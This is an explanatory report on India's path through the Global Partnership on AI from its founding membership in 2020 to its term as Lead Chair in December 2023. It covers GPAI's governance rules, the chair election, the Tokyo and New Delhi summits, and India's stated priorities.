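# India's path to the chair of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2023

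## The Global Partnership on AI and India's entry in 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is a body in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of AI. India helped to found it in June 2020 and won an election for its rotating chair in 2022. Three members hold a chair at any one time, but only one leads. India became incoming chair in Tokyo in November 2022, when Japan became Lead Chair, and took over as Lead Chair at a summit in New Delhi in December 2023.

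Writing from the time often blurs the difference between chair and incoming chair. Swarajya's *After taking over G20 presidency, India to assume the chair*, a magazine report from November 2022, calls the Tokyo meeting a "symbolic takeover from France". Digital India's official page, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, also describes India as "Council Chair" from November 2022 in one sentence and as incoming chair for 2023 in the next.

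### What the founders set up

The idea for GPAI came from Canada and France. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, Joanna Shields, who chaired GPAI's experts in its first two years, traced it to Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, and to the G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019. GPAI formally launched on 15 June 2020 with its *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, which was still completing its accession.

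GPAI's members shared a commitment to the OECD AI Principles, a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The recommendation also includes advice for governments on research funding, data sharing, regulation, skills and international cooperation. India does not belong to the OECD, but GPAI members do not have to, as long as they endorse these values.

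The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI". Experts from industry, civil society, government and universities would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19. The OECD would host a secretariat in Paris. Two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, would give the experts administrative and research help. The founders expected the OECD to keep leading international AI policy, using GPAI's scientific and technical work as evidence.

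### How GPAI works

The detailed rules are in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). The GPAI Council approved this revised text in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, after India's election, so it governed India's time as chair but not the election itself.

Paragraphs 2 and 7 limit what any chair could do. Under paragraph 2, membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Under paragraph 7, GPAI concentrates on applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and stays out of national defence. It usually produces reports, datasets, software tools and practical recommendations.

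Some writers have described GPAI in grander terms than paragraph 7 supports. Nachiappan and Rajeev (2021) wrote in *India, Singapore and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for a Singaporean and an Indian institute, that it "seeks to craft global rules". Shields wrote of its role to "set the standards" for AI.

The Council has the final say and meets in two formats. Ministers or their deputies meet once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admits new members, approves the themes of the experts' work and can issue public statements. Officials meet three times a year as the Executive Council, which does most of the governing. It appoints the experts, approves their projects through an annual work plan, opens and closes working groups, and agrees the budget.

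The Steering Committee has six seats for governments and six for experts. The three chairs of the Council hold three of the government seats, and the Executive Council fills the other three, one of them with an emerging or developing country. The expert seats go to the experts' chair and one person each from science, industry, civil society, the trade unions and international organisations.

The Steering Committee seems to have lost some power in the 2022 revision. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the committee previously set up working groups and assessed countries that applied to join, and its non-government members outnumbered its government members six to five. Under the new terms, the Executive Council does both jobs, and the committee offers proposals and views. Every member government sits on the Executive Council, and experts attend only by invitation, so the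 revision gave governments more control over decisions.

All appointed experts form the Multistakeholder Expert Group. They serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer, and are unpaid by GPAI. Each member government may nominate up to three experts, and other people may nominate themselves. The total may not exceed six times the number of GPAI members. GPAI had 29 members in October 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a record of a conference session, so the group could have up to 174 experts, including up to 87 government nominees. Members have since committed to merging the group with the OECD's network of AI experts, according to a declaration released by India's Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

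A project begins as a proposal from a working group. The Steering Committee combines the proposals into a work plan, the Executive Council approves the plan, and the experts who lead each project sign off on what it produces. The centres in Montreal and Paris, called Expert Support Centres in the 2022 terms, organise the meetings and help with the projects.

Members pay for the secretariat in equal shares, although the payments are formally voluntary and the Council can grant exceptions. None of that money goes to the support centres, which depend on national funding. Members and outside donors fund projects through voluntary contributions, either to a common pool or to individual projects. The only real veto in the system allows any member government to block a significant outside collaboration that a support centre plans on a project.

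### The three chairs

Under paragraphs 28 to 30 of GPAI's terms, the Council elects one member each year, by simple majority, as Incoming Support Chair. That member becomes Lead Chair after a year and Outgoing Support Chair after another. An elected country therefore serves three years in office, which for India were 2023 to 2025, according to Digital India.

The Lead Chair presides over the Council, normally hosts the Ministerial Council and the annual summit, and takes the lead in speaking publicly for the members, under the guidance of the Executive Council. It also co-chairs the Steering Committee with the chair of the experts. The Lead Chair can call extra meetings of the Executive Council and decide whether ministers meet in person or online. It can also shorten the usual two-week period for members to object to a written proposal, after consulting the two other chairs.

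The best chance to shape the agenda comes a year earlier, because it is the incoming chair that proposes the themes for the experts' work in the following year. The procedure has four steps:

1. The experts suggest themes of their own.
2. The incoming chair drafts a proposal, drawing on those suggestions and on GPAI's existing work, and consults the Lead Chair and the outgoing chair.
3. The Executive Council discusses the draft and settles a final version.
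4. The Ministerial Council approves it.

India's turn to propose themes came in 2023, while Japan was leading. India had the right to write the first draft, but the other governments could change it before ministers saw it.

The voting rules limit what a chair can do. GPAI takes most decisions without a vote, but if a member objects, the proposal needs a two-thirds majority. With all 29 members voting, that means 20 votes, so ten governments could block a chair's proposal. The terms give the chair no veto over Council decisions and no casting vote. The chair also can't direct the experts, who are solely responsible for what they publish, or commit other members' money to a project, so it would have to persuade members to share anything expensive.

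### India joins

India announced its membership on the day of the launch. Swarajya's *India becomes a founding member of new Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* reported that Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister for electronics and information technology, broke the news on Twitter. The Press Information Bureau published the official announcement, *India joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as a founding member* (2020). The news site The Quint attributed it to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which later represented India in GPAI.

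Much of the release repeats the founders' joint statement, in places word for word. It keeps the references to human rights and inclusion but omits those to shared democratic values and the OECD recommendation. Little can be inferred from these omissions, because the release is only four paragraphs long and India had endorsed the full statement. But the government's additions are about standing and growth. It said that India was joining "the league of leading economies" and would take an active part in the global development of AI, drawing on its "experience around use of digital technologies for inclusive growth". Press coverage added little. The Tribune's *India joins GPAI as founding member to support responsible, human-centric development* is an agency report made up almost entirely of the release.

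The government supported the claim of experience by pointing to a National AI Strategy and a National AI Portal. It called both recent, though the strategy was about two years old. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had launched it in 2018 as "AI for All". The strategy concentrated on fields such as agriculture, health and education, where NITI Aayog thought public investment would have to lead, according to Drishti IAS's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a page for civil-service exam candidates. The portal is a website that collects information on AI developments in India. A division of MeitY built it with Nasscom, the software industry's association.

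The strategy aimed mostly to get AI into use quickly. NITI Aayog described its aim as "rapid adoption of AI" in its *Working Document* (2020), a discussion draft on responsible AI prepared for a consultation on 21 July 2020. India was thus still drafting its approach to responsible AI five weeks after it joined a partnership on the subject. The strategy did raise ethics, bias and privacy as problems, so the work was more unfinished than neglected.

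India's law on data was unfinished too. The government was running 44 large e-governance projects, in fields from tax to the courts, and hoped to use AI to analyse the large amount of data they produced. Nachiappan and Rajeev wrote in 2021 that much of this data existed "in a regulatory vacuum". A personal data protection bill had not yet passed, and researchers and companies could not easily get access to the large datasets held by public bodies. Their report came out of a round table of officials, academics and business people in September 2020, so it is a fair guide to how people in the field saw the problem a few months after India joined.

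### What India contributed before the 2022 election

India's role in GPAI over the next two years is harder to establish. Digital India's page credits the country with "a substantial contribution to the GPAI's aims and objectives" but gives no example from GPAI and mentions domestic projects only in general terms. The working groups' reports are more useful because they name people.

In 2020, six experts from Indian institutions served in three of GPAI's four working groups, two in each. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) lists Partha Pratim Chakrabarti of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and Rajeev Sangal of the International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad. The *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists P. J. Narayanan, also of the International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad, and V. Kamakoti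 of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) lists Uday B. Desai, a former director of the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, and Ajay Shah of the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy.

The founding governments designated most of these first experts, so the Indian government presumably chose the Indian ones. It did not control their later work, which should not be counted as the government's.

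Desai had the most visible role. He led the design of a "living lab", a mainly virtual space, perhaps with some physical laboratories, where companies, researchers and governments could compare experiments with AI at work. In November 2021 the lab was still at an early stage; the co-chairs wrote in GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) that they had started to design and develop it. The group was also building a catalogue of AI systems in real workplaces, but it included no cases from India. Of the 54 cases from 2020, 54 per cent came from Western Europe and 20 per cent from North America, with the rest from Eastern Europe and from East and South-East Asia. Students added 30 more in 2021 through interviews in Canada, France, Italy and Spain.

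Indian experts and organisations played a larger part in the work on data governance. Narayanan joined a committee on data justice, meaning fair access to data and fair representation in it. The Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, did much of the work on data trusts, in which independent trustees look after data on behalf of the people it comes from and owe them a legal duty of loyalty. Aapti and the Open Data Institute in Britain surveyed 45 organisations and researchers, and Aapti alone reviewed the law in 11 jurisdictions, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021). The funding came from GPAI's Montreal centre and the British government, not from India's government.

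By November 2022 a third Indian expert, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, had joined the group, and small farms in India had become one of its three test cases for data trusts. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2022) described a trust in which farmers would share their data in return for better-tailored advice. The other cases were cycling in London and people displaced by climate change in Peru. The findings for London were favourable. For India and Peru the team found obstacles, above all that local law might not give people the data rights on which a trust depends. Nachiappan and Rajeev had described much the same gap. The group next studied climate migration around Lake Chad.

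The co-chairs credited their extra funding that year to British and Singaporean government agencies. The Indian government's only documented contributions before the 2022 vote were its signature on the founding statement, the experts it nominated, and the share of the secretariat's costs that every member was expected to pay.

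## India's election as incoming chair and the Tokyo meeting of November 2022

According to Digital India, the government's nomination for the chair presented India as a front-runner in AI and a major economy of the Global South. Neither claim concerned India's work inside GPAI, where the government had few achievements to cite. But India would be the first large developing country to hold the chair, since the three countries ahead of it in the rotation (Canada, France and Japan) all belong to the G7.

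### The vote

On Sunday 20 November 2022, the day before the Tokyo summit opened, MeitY announced that India had won the election with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. It said Canada and the United States came next. Indian Bureaucracy, a news site about the civil service, reprinted the statement as *Rajeev Chandrasekhar to represent India at the handover ceremony in Tokyo* (2022).

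GPAI then had 25 members, so if all of them voted, at least 17 put India first. Most of those 17 must have been richer countries. *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a set of slides in Japanese from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, lists the members as of June that year. All belonged to the OECD except Brazil, Singapore, the European Union and India itself, so at least 13 of those 17 were OECD countries.

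It is less clear whom India beat. MeitY's mention of first preferences suggests that members ranked the candidates. According to the ministry, Canada and the United States won the two additional government seats on the Steering Committee by placing next in the count, so a single ballot apparently filled both kinds of post. Canada may have wanted only the committee seat, since it was just finishing its year as outgoing chair and would have been an odd candidate to start the three-year rotation again.

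MeitY did not name any other candidates or give the number of votes or the date of the ballot. GPAI does not seem to have published these details either. Members must have voted by 20 November. The previous year's process does not help to date the vote, because the ministerial meeting of November 2021 decided that Japan would be chair, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whereas MeitY announced India's victory before ministers had met.

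The vote made India the only emerging economy among the Steering Committee's five government members, replacing Brazil. Japan, the United States, Canada and France kept their seats. Two days after MeitY's announcement, the Council approved the revised terms that added a sixth seat, reserved for an emerging or developing country.

### The Tokyo summit

GPAI held its third annual summit at the Hotel Chinzanso in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November. About 300 people attended in person and about 300 online, according to *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a report on the results by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The opening session, a plenary of the experts, a meeting of the Executive Council and a dialogue between ministers took up most of the first day. Experts and Japanese organisations also ran 21 side events over the two days.

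Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, spoke live by video at the half-hour opening session. So did France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Chandrasekhar promised to work with other members on a framework for using AI to benefit the public while guarding against misuse.

Ministers made their decisions on the second day, in a two-and-a-half-hour meeting chaired by Ayano Kunimitsu, a Japanese parliamentary vice-minister. They adopted a declaration, the first at a GPAI summit. Yoichi Iida, a senior official at Japan's communications ministry, explained why in October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference. He said Japan had thought that GPAI needed to get its message across to the rest of the world more strongly, according to IGF's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a rough transcript of the session.

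GPAI's *Ministers' Declaration* (2022) has 13 short paragraphs, and much of it is general. Ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles, opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI, and called for closer work between governments and experts. They were more specific about money, welcoming further contributions from members to the secretariat and to a proposed common fund for the experts' projects. The fund mattered because Canada and France had historically provided the basic budget for projects, as Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, told the IGF session.

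At the same meeting, ministers approved the revised Terms of Reference, which prepared the way for this fund, and the 2023 work plan and budget. They also admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, which brought the membership to 29. Senegal was the first African member. The four joined too late to vote for India, but they made the group India would lead somewhat less dominated by rich countries.

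Ministers also accepted a fourth priority theme for GPAI, the use of AI to build a resilient society, which Japan had proposed as incoming chair. The three existing themes were climate change, health and the effects of AI on human rights. Japan's example suggested that India could add a theme of its own when it became chair in 2023, without replacing the existing ones.

### What India took over

MeitY issued a second statement on the first day of the summit. Indian Bureaucracy reprinted this one too, under the title *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*. The statement begins "India today assumed the Chair" and describes Chandrasekhar's appearance as part of a "symbolic takeover from France". *India assumes chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, published by 5 Dariya News on 22 November 2022, dates the event to Monday, 21 November.

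The ministers gave a different account the next day. In paragraph 13 of their GPAI declaration, they welcomed "the election of India as Incoming Chair for 2023" and supported the plans of Japan, "Lead Chair for 2023". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications likewise named Japan as chair, for one year from November 2022, in its press release of 24 November, *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). In its longer report in Japanese, the ministry called France the previous chair and India the next one.

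The declaration should settle which country India succeeded, because it was a joint text of GPAI's members, including India. Japan took over the lead from France, which became outgoing chair. India succeeded Japan as incoming chair in Tokyo and as Lead Chair a year later, and did not take over a post from France either time.

The day before the summit, in its statement of 20 November, MeitY correctly listed Japan as "Lead Council Chair", France as outgoing chair and India as incoming chair, two paragraphs below the passage about a takeover from France. The ministry used "Council Chair" as a label for all three posts, which may explain some of the confusion, as may the wish for a good headline. Its second statement left out the list of seats, so anyone who read only that statement could not have known that Japan would lead.

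Journalists mostly repeated what MeitY told them. *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (Singal, 2022), in the magazine Business Today, reported both that India was taking over from France and that Japan was lead chair, without noting the conflict. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, repeated the claim about France after the summit. *AI for All*, an article about India on the OECD's AI policy website, more accurately called the country GPAI's "chair in waiting".

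### The chairs from 2022 to 2024

Ministers named the three chairs for 2022 in the Tokyo declaration. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which they approved in New Delhi, they named the three for 2023 and India as Lead Chair for 2024. The Press Information Bureau identified the other two chairs for 2024, Japan and Serbia, in a release about a ministerial meeting in New Delhi in July 2024.

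| Year | Lead Chair | Incoming chair | Outgoing chair | Summit at the start of the lead term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France | Japan | Canada | Paris, November 2021 |
| 2023 | Japan | India | France | Tokyo, November 2022 |
| 2024 | India | Serbia | Japan | New Delhi, December 2023 |

The last column is based on custom, because the Terms of Reference do not say when in its term a Lead Chair hosts the summit. Iida explained at the IGF session that a Lead Chair hosts its summit "on the very first day of the chair tenure". Japan had therefore taken over from France at its own summit in Tokyo.

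By the same custom, New Delhi hosted the summit of 12 to 14 December 2023 because India's year as Lead Chair was beginning. The arrangement looks odd without Iida's explanation because the official labels follow the calendar year. India, the chair for 2024, hosted the 2023 summit, and Japan, the chair for 2023, hosted the 2022 summit.

This also explains why writers give different dates for India's chairmanship. Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) counted from the Tokyo meeting. The magazine probably took the years from MeitY's statement, in which "2022-2023" refers to the Steering Committee that India was joining as incoming chair. The year 2023 fits both India's time as incoming chair and the start of its lead, which came only in December. The best label for the period in which India led is 2024. Ministers used it in New Delhi and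 again a year later in GPAI's *Belgrade Declaration* (2024), and Digital India uses it on a page last updated in July 2025.

Official documents also differ on the year of Japan's term. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wrote in its slides that Japan would chair GPAI in 2022, the year its term began, while the Tokyo declaration gives 2023.

Serbia's turn fit the table's pattern less neatly. In GPAI's *New Delhi Declaration* (2024), adopted that July, ministers welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair for 2024-25, less than two years after it had joined in Tokyo. They also announced a partnership with the OECD, with new governing bodies. By the GPAI declaration from Belgrade in December 2024, Serbia's title for 2025 had become "co-Chair".

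### The link with the G20 presidency

A few days before the Tokyo summit, Indonesia had passed India the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, at the mid-November summit in Bali. India's G20 presidency formally began on 1 December 2022.

The government presented India's GPAI chair and G20 presidency together. MeitY opened its first statement by saying that India would take the GPAI chair "close on the heels of assuming the presidency of G20", and it made the same link near the top of its second. Chandrasekhar also linked them on Twitter on 20 November. The minister's post, which appears in Entrepreneur India's *India To Take Over the Chair of the Global Partnership* (2022), put the G20 presidency first and the "Chairmanship" of GPAI second, and credited both to India under Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

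When MeitY spoke of India "assuming" the G20 presidency, the presidency was still 11 days away, and India would not lead GPAI for more than a year. Pairing the two announcements also misled at least one news organisation. ETV Bharat (2022) reported that India would take over GPAI "once it assumes G20 presidency on December 1", but its next sentence gave 21 November as the date of the takeover.

Countries take turns at the G20 presidency by agreement, but India had to win votes for the GPAI chair, so the GPAI result was better evidence of what other governments thought of India's role in AI. MeitY drew a broad conclusion from the result, claiming in its first statement that the chair showed how "the world" saw India as a trusted technology partner. The voters were 25 governments and institutions that had already signed up to a common set of values, and China was not among them. Still, winning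 two-thirds of their votes was a sign of confidence in India.

India was only the incoming chair of GPAI throughout its G20 presidency, which ended on 30 November 2023, 12 days before GPAI's New Delhi summit opened. It could still try to connect the two bodies' work. Ministers had not mentioned the G20 in GPAI's Tokyo declaration. In New Delhi they listed it first among the bodies that GPAI should work with, and in their declaration they acknowledged GPAI's contribution to the statement that G20 leaders had issued in the same city that September. They did not specify what GPAI had contributed.

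## India's year as incoming chair and the preparation of the New Delhi summit

As incoming chair in 2023, India had to propose GPAI's themes for the following year and prepare to host the summit at which it would take over from Japan. MeitY handled both. Two of its officials, Abhishek Singh and Kavita Bhatia, presented the plans on 11 October at the IGF conference, in a session the ministry had organised.

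Singh sat on GPAI's Steering Committee. IGF listed Singh for the session as chief executive of two MeitY bodies: the Digital India Corporation, a company that supports the government's digital programmes, and IndiaAI, the ministry's AI initiative. Bhatia coordinated the ministry's Emerging Technologies Division. By the time of the summit, their superior was S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, or top civil servant, who served under the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Chandrasekhar, who had spoken at the Tokyo summit, was the junior minister. Less senior staff seem to have handled much of the paperwork, since companies wanting to exhibit or compete for a prize at the summit wrote to mailboxes for the ministry's GPAI "fellows".

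### Generative AI and the experts' agenda

GPAI's plans for 2023 went out of date almost at once. Ministers approved the year's work plan in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later.

According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the United States asked the experts for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the existing problems with AI. Inma Martinez, a technology adviser who chaired the experts, met the support centres and the heads of the working groups in January. She proposed a "town hall" where governments could question the experts directly. The experts invited every member country to the meeting, which took place on 15 May.

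Governments asked which risks existing rules failed to cover, and whether large language models needed broader requirements because people could use them for many purposes. They also asked about copyright, legal liability and ways to tell AI-generated content from human work. The experts recommended, among other things, giving scientists and developers the resources to build AI themselves, as a complement to commercial development. This was close to India's theme as chair of sharing computing power and data for research.

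The town hall also produced a proposal for a project called Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first to involve all four working groups. A dedicated team would take up questions that the groups had missed and answer queries from governments. A few days later, from 19 to 21 May, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started a process on generative AI. GPAI was to contribute practical projects to that process. Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI that year.

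Governments and experts met again in Montreal on 25 and 26 September for GPAI's first Innovation Workshop. CEIMIA, the support centre in Montreal, had proposed such a workshop in earlier years. *Recent participations of the CEIMIA team* (Houde, 2023) reports delegates from 17 member countries, while GPAI counted 80 participants from 18 countries.

The organisers surveyed the members' concerns beforehand and then put officials and experts into mixed teams. Each team listed as many problems as it could and chose the most important, then did the same with solutions. On the second day the teams drew up plans and pitched them. They came up with 44 ideas in 12 hours of work. The organisers cancelled a planned third track, on climate change, because too few people wanted it, even though climate was one of GPAI's four priorities. Of the two remaining tracks, one covered how to govern generative AI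 and other advanced systems, and the other covered how to limit their harm.

The experts' work plan for 2024 contained 25 projects, of which 13 continued from 2023 and 12 were new. Five project titles mentioned generative AI or generative models, and three of those were new projects on the future of work. The experts were therefore adding generative AI to their existing work more than replacing that work.

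The new proposals also needed money beyond the basic budget from Canada and France, so the experts invited governments to adopt them. Five came from the Innovation Workshop and did not yet have project teams. The first of these was a plan to coordinate access to computing power, which would have suited India well. Another was about climate change, despite the cancelled track.

India's role in the town hall and the workshop is hard to trace because the published accounts mostly treat the member governments as a group. Its role in the year's other series of meetings is clearer.

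### The four convenings

MeitY arranged one public meeting, which it called a "convening", for each of GPAI's working groups. The convenings were meant to publicize GPAI's work and let the experts present it to member countries, according to *India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI* (2023), an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Bhatia told the IGF session that the ministry also wanted companies to describe their experience and say what they hoped to get from GPAI.

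India held the first convening on 1 June and had held three by 11 October. Bhatia listed their topics as data governance, commercialisation and responsible AI. If that list is chronological, the June meeting was on data governance. The fourth and last convening, on the future of work, followed in early November. Houde reported that the working group's co-chairs and project leaders presented their progress there and discussed it with the participants.

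The results of these meetings are harder to establish. Neither MeitY nor GPAI seems to have published attendance figures. Houde's account of the fourth meeting links to a policy brief, but the GPAI experts' annual report mentions the series only in passing. In the 2024 work plan, the experts labelled five projects as products of the Innovation Workshop and none as products of the convenings. The convenings probably did more to introduce GPAI's experts to Indian companies and researchers than to change what the experts worked on.

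MeitY kept the format after India became Lead Chair. On 3 April 2024 it held an online meeting on AI for small farmers in the Global South, according to *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*, a page on the OECD's AI policy website. This time the ministry planned the meeting to prepare for the next Innovation Workshop, in Paris that May, so the discussion had a more direct way to influence GPAI's projects.

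### The open calls

During the convenings, MeitY invited people from outside GPAI to contribute to the summit through separate calls for research papers, prize entries and exhibitors.

The call for papers came first, on 24 July, for a symposium on responsible AI in the public sector that MeitY organised with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. CeRAI's *Advancing Responsible AI in Public Sector Applications* (2023) set a deadline of 20 August for abstracts. Longer abstracts were due by 30 September and full papers by 1 December. CeRAI offered successful authors a place on the summit programme and the chance to contribute to an edited book.

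The summit's research symposium received more than 150 submissions from 38 countries, according to MeitY's *Global Partnership on AI(GPAI) Annual Summit Research Symposium* (2023). A later government release, which India Education Diary reprinted as *Research Symposium at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the number of countries as "over 36". A committee from universities, industry and government accepted 11 submissions, about 7 per cent. A second track for invited speakers added four papers, for a total of 15.

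Many of the papers fitted the theme. One was a case study of AI in Rwanda's health care, and another proposed public registers of the algorithms that governments use. A third, with some authors from NITI Aayog, tested several AI systems that screen for diabetic eye disease in public clinics. Others had less to do with the public sector. Arun Sundararajan of New York University wrote about intellectual property in generative AI, and co-wrote a paper with three others on the risk that many organisations would rely on the same few models and so fail together.

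MeitY opened the AI Gamechangers award on 12 September and closed it on 15 November. Entrants had to be registered startups, from any country, and could choose between two categories, according to MeitY's *AI Gamechangers Award* (2023):

- The governance category was for companies at least two years old whose product a public service had at least piloted. They had to show how public-sector AI could explain its decisions to the people using it.
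- The "NextGen" category was for companies at least a year old with a pilot or proof of concept in generative AI. They could offer either a reliable way to detect AI-generated content or a promising use of the technology.

The question about detection matched one of the main recommendations of GPAI's experts, who wanted companies that released large new models to provide a tool for recognising the models' output. The first prize in each category was one million rupees (about 12,000 US dollars at the time), with smaller prizes for second and third place. MeitY also offered to help finalists pay for travel to New Delhi.

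A review committee chose ten finalists. The government's announcement, which India Education Diary reprinted as *AI Gamechangers Award at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit* (2023), did not give the number of entries. All ten finalists appear to be Indian companies, although MeitY had advertised the award as a "global platform". They included Qure.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays, and KissanAI, which gives farmers spoken advice in several languages. One company used AI to summarise news and counter misinformation. The announcement did not describe any of the ten products as a detector of AI-generated content, so the award did more to promote Indian startups than to answer the experts' question.

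The third call was for the Global AI Expo, in Hall 14 of Pragati Maidan, an exhibition complex in New Delhi. Companies, startups and educational institutions anywhere in the world could apply for a stand, according to *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), a notice on MyGov, the government's public participation website. MeitY suggested 17 fields, including farming, railways, law and cyber-security. It extended the deadline to 15 November and promised decisions by 24 November, which left exhibitors 18 days to prepare. According to the government, more than 100 startups exhibited.

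### Who could take part

At the October IGF session, Singh invited member countries to organise side events and said that more than 50 people had already attended a meeting in India to suggest topics. An official from Slovakia, which was not a member but was considering joining, asked whether non-member governments could come. Singh answered that the ministerial and Steering Committee meetings were for members only, but that outsiders could join the side events.

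Someone from The Dialogue, a think tank in Delhi, asked the same question on behalf of civil society and received a similar answer. The invitation seems to have been genuine, because The Dialogue's founder, Kazim Rizvi, moderated one of the first side events in December. The US-India Business Council was also trying to arrange a session, on AI innovation and commercialisation, according to *Access Alert* (2023), a briefing for companies by the consultancy Access Partnership, but no session on the final agenda carries the council's name.

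### The programme on the eve of the summit

The agenda (GPAI, 2023) lists eight sessions as GPAI's own. Four were invitation-only: the Executive Council, the Ministerial Council, the Steering Committee and the experts' annual plenary. The Executive Council would meet on the evening of 12 December and the Ministerial Council for three hours the next afternoon. The other four sessions, one for each working group, had no such restriction.

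As host, India chose the rest of the programme, which consisted mainly of 26 numbered side events and nine more run by GPAI's experts. Japan had hosted 21 side events in Tokyo, but India planned 35 and added the expo, the award and a student competition. The side events included the symposium, the award ceremony and an invitation-only session on the outcome of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had held at Bletchley Park in early November. Others covered subjects that mattered to the Indian government, such as farming, digital public services and the gap in AI between rich and poor countries.

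The Pitch Fest on 13 December, where experts would present current projects to possible donors, may have been the most useful addition for GPAI itself, because the new work plan was short of money.

The public and private parts of the summit often ran at the same time. Ministers were to meet while public sessions on farming and digital services took place in other rooms, and the experts' plenary clashed with three side events, including one on the safe use of generative AI. The Executive Council was due to sit from 6.30 to 9.30 p.m. on the first day, although dinner and a cultural event began at 7. The text also showed signs of haste, as the organisers used the same paragraph about business adoption for a session on education and one on turning AI research into products.

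CIOTechOutlook's *India In Talks on Ethical AI use and Guardrails* (2023) reported that Vaishnaw, introducing the summit to the press, said the world's thinking on AI was "converging". The prime minister's office announced in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate the annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) summit* (2023) that Narendra Modi would open the summit at about 5 p.m. on 12 December. The office expected more than 50 GPAI experts and more than 150 speakers, and named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Reliance Jio among the companies taking part.

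The government was less consistent about how many members would send delegations. In its release on the symposium, it said all 29 would, but in its release on the award, it said 26 countries and the European Union. After the summit, it reported delegates from all 29.

*Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), the closing summary published by India Education Diary, claimed a total attendance of more than 22,000, including over 15,000 online. That leaves roughly 7,000 people in New Delhi, compared with about 300 who attended the Tokyo summit in person. Most of the increase must have come from events India opened to the public, since GPAI still had 29 members and the experts' group had only about 150 people.

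## India's stated priorities and what became of them

India does not seem to have published a programme for its time as chair. Its aims appear in speeches, interviews and conference talks between November 2022 and December 2023. Officials sometimes talked about rules for AI and sometimes about access to the resources needed to build it.

### How the aims developed

Chandrasekhar's address to the Tokyo summit was mostly about rules. He promised a framework that would include "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm". MeitY's statement on the speech, reprinted by Indian Bureaucracy, also mentioned a planned policy on equitable access to non-personal data within India. A year later the ministry asked for something similar between countries.

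That same month, Singh added the Global South to India's priorities, promising on the state broadcaster Doordarshan to put the concerns of developing countries "on par with those of developed countries", as Swarajya reported. In the same answer, Singh mentioned Indian entrepreneurs and AI startups, so the government was thinking of national benefits too.

Bhatia gave the fullest list on 11 October 2023, at the IGF session. India wanted:

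- closer work between GPAI's members and its experts;
- GPAI to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization (WHO) is for health;
- more visibility for GPAI's outputs, and more use of them;
- a larger membership;
- equitable access to computing power, data, software and testbeds (facilities for trying out systems) for countries that lacked them.

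Chandrasekhar's framework was not a separate item on this list, but it came up again before the summit. On 4 December, Singh told a conference in Delhi that the G7's Hiroshima process, the G20 declaration, the Bletchley declaration and American guidelines had common elements. Singh wanted to bring them "under the consensus of one umbrella" and have one global policy with light regulation, according to ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* (2023). Singh hoped the New Delhi declaration would include principles such as access to computing power, secure datasets and unbiased algorithms.

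Vaishnaw was more cautious on 11 December, the day before the summit. The minister told the press that India was still negotiating the declaration with the other members, and that it would cover the proper uses of AI and the limits on it. Vaishnaw also spoke of a "collaborative structure" to make AI available to many more people, and of work on sustainable agriculture, CIOTechOutlook reported.

### What ministers agreed in December 2023

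The agenda allowed three hours for the ministers' meeting on 13 December. According to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), an agency report, the meeting lasted four and a half hours by Chandrasekhar's account, and all 29 members adopted the declaration.

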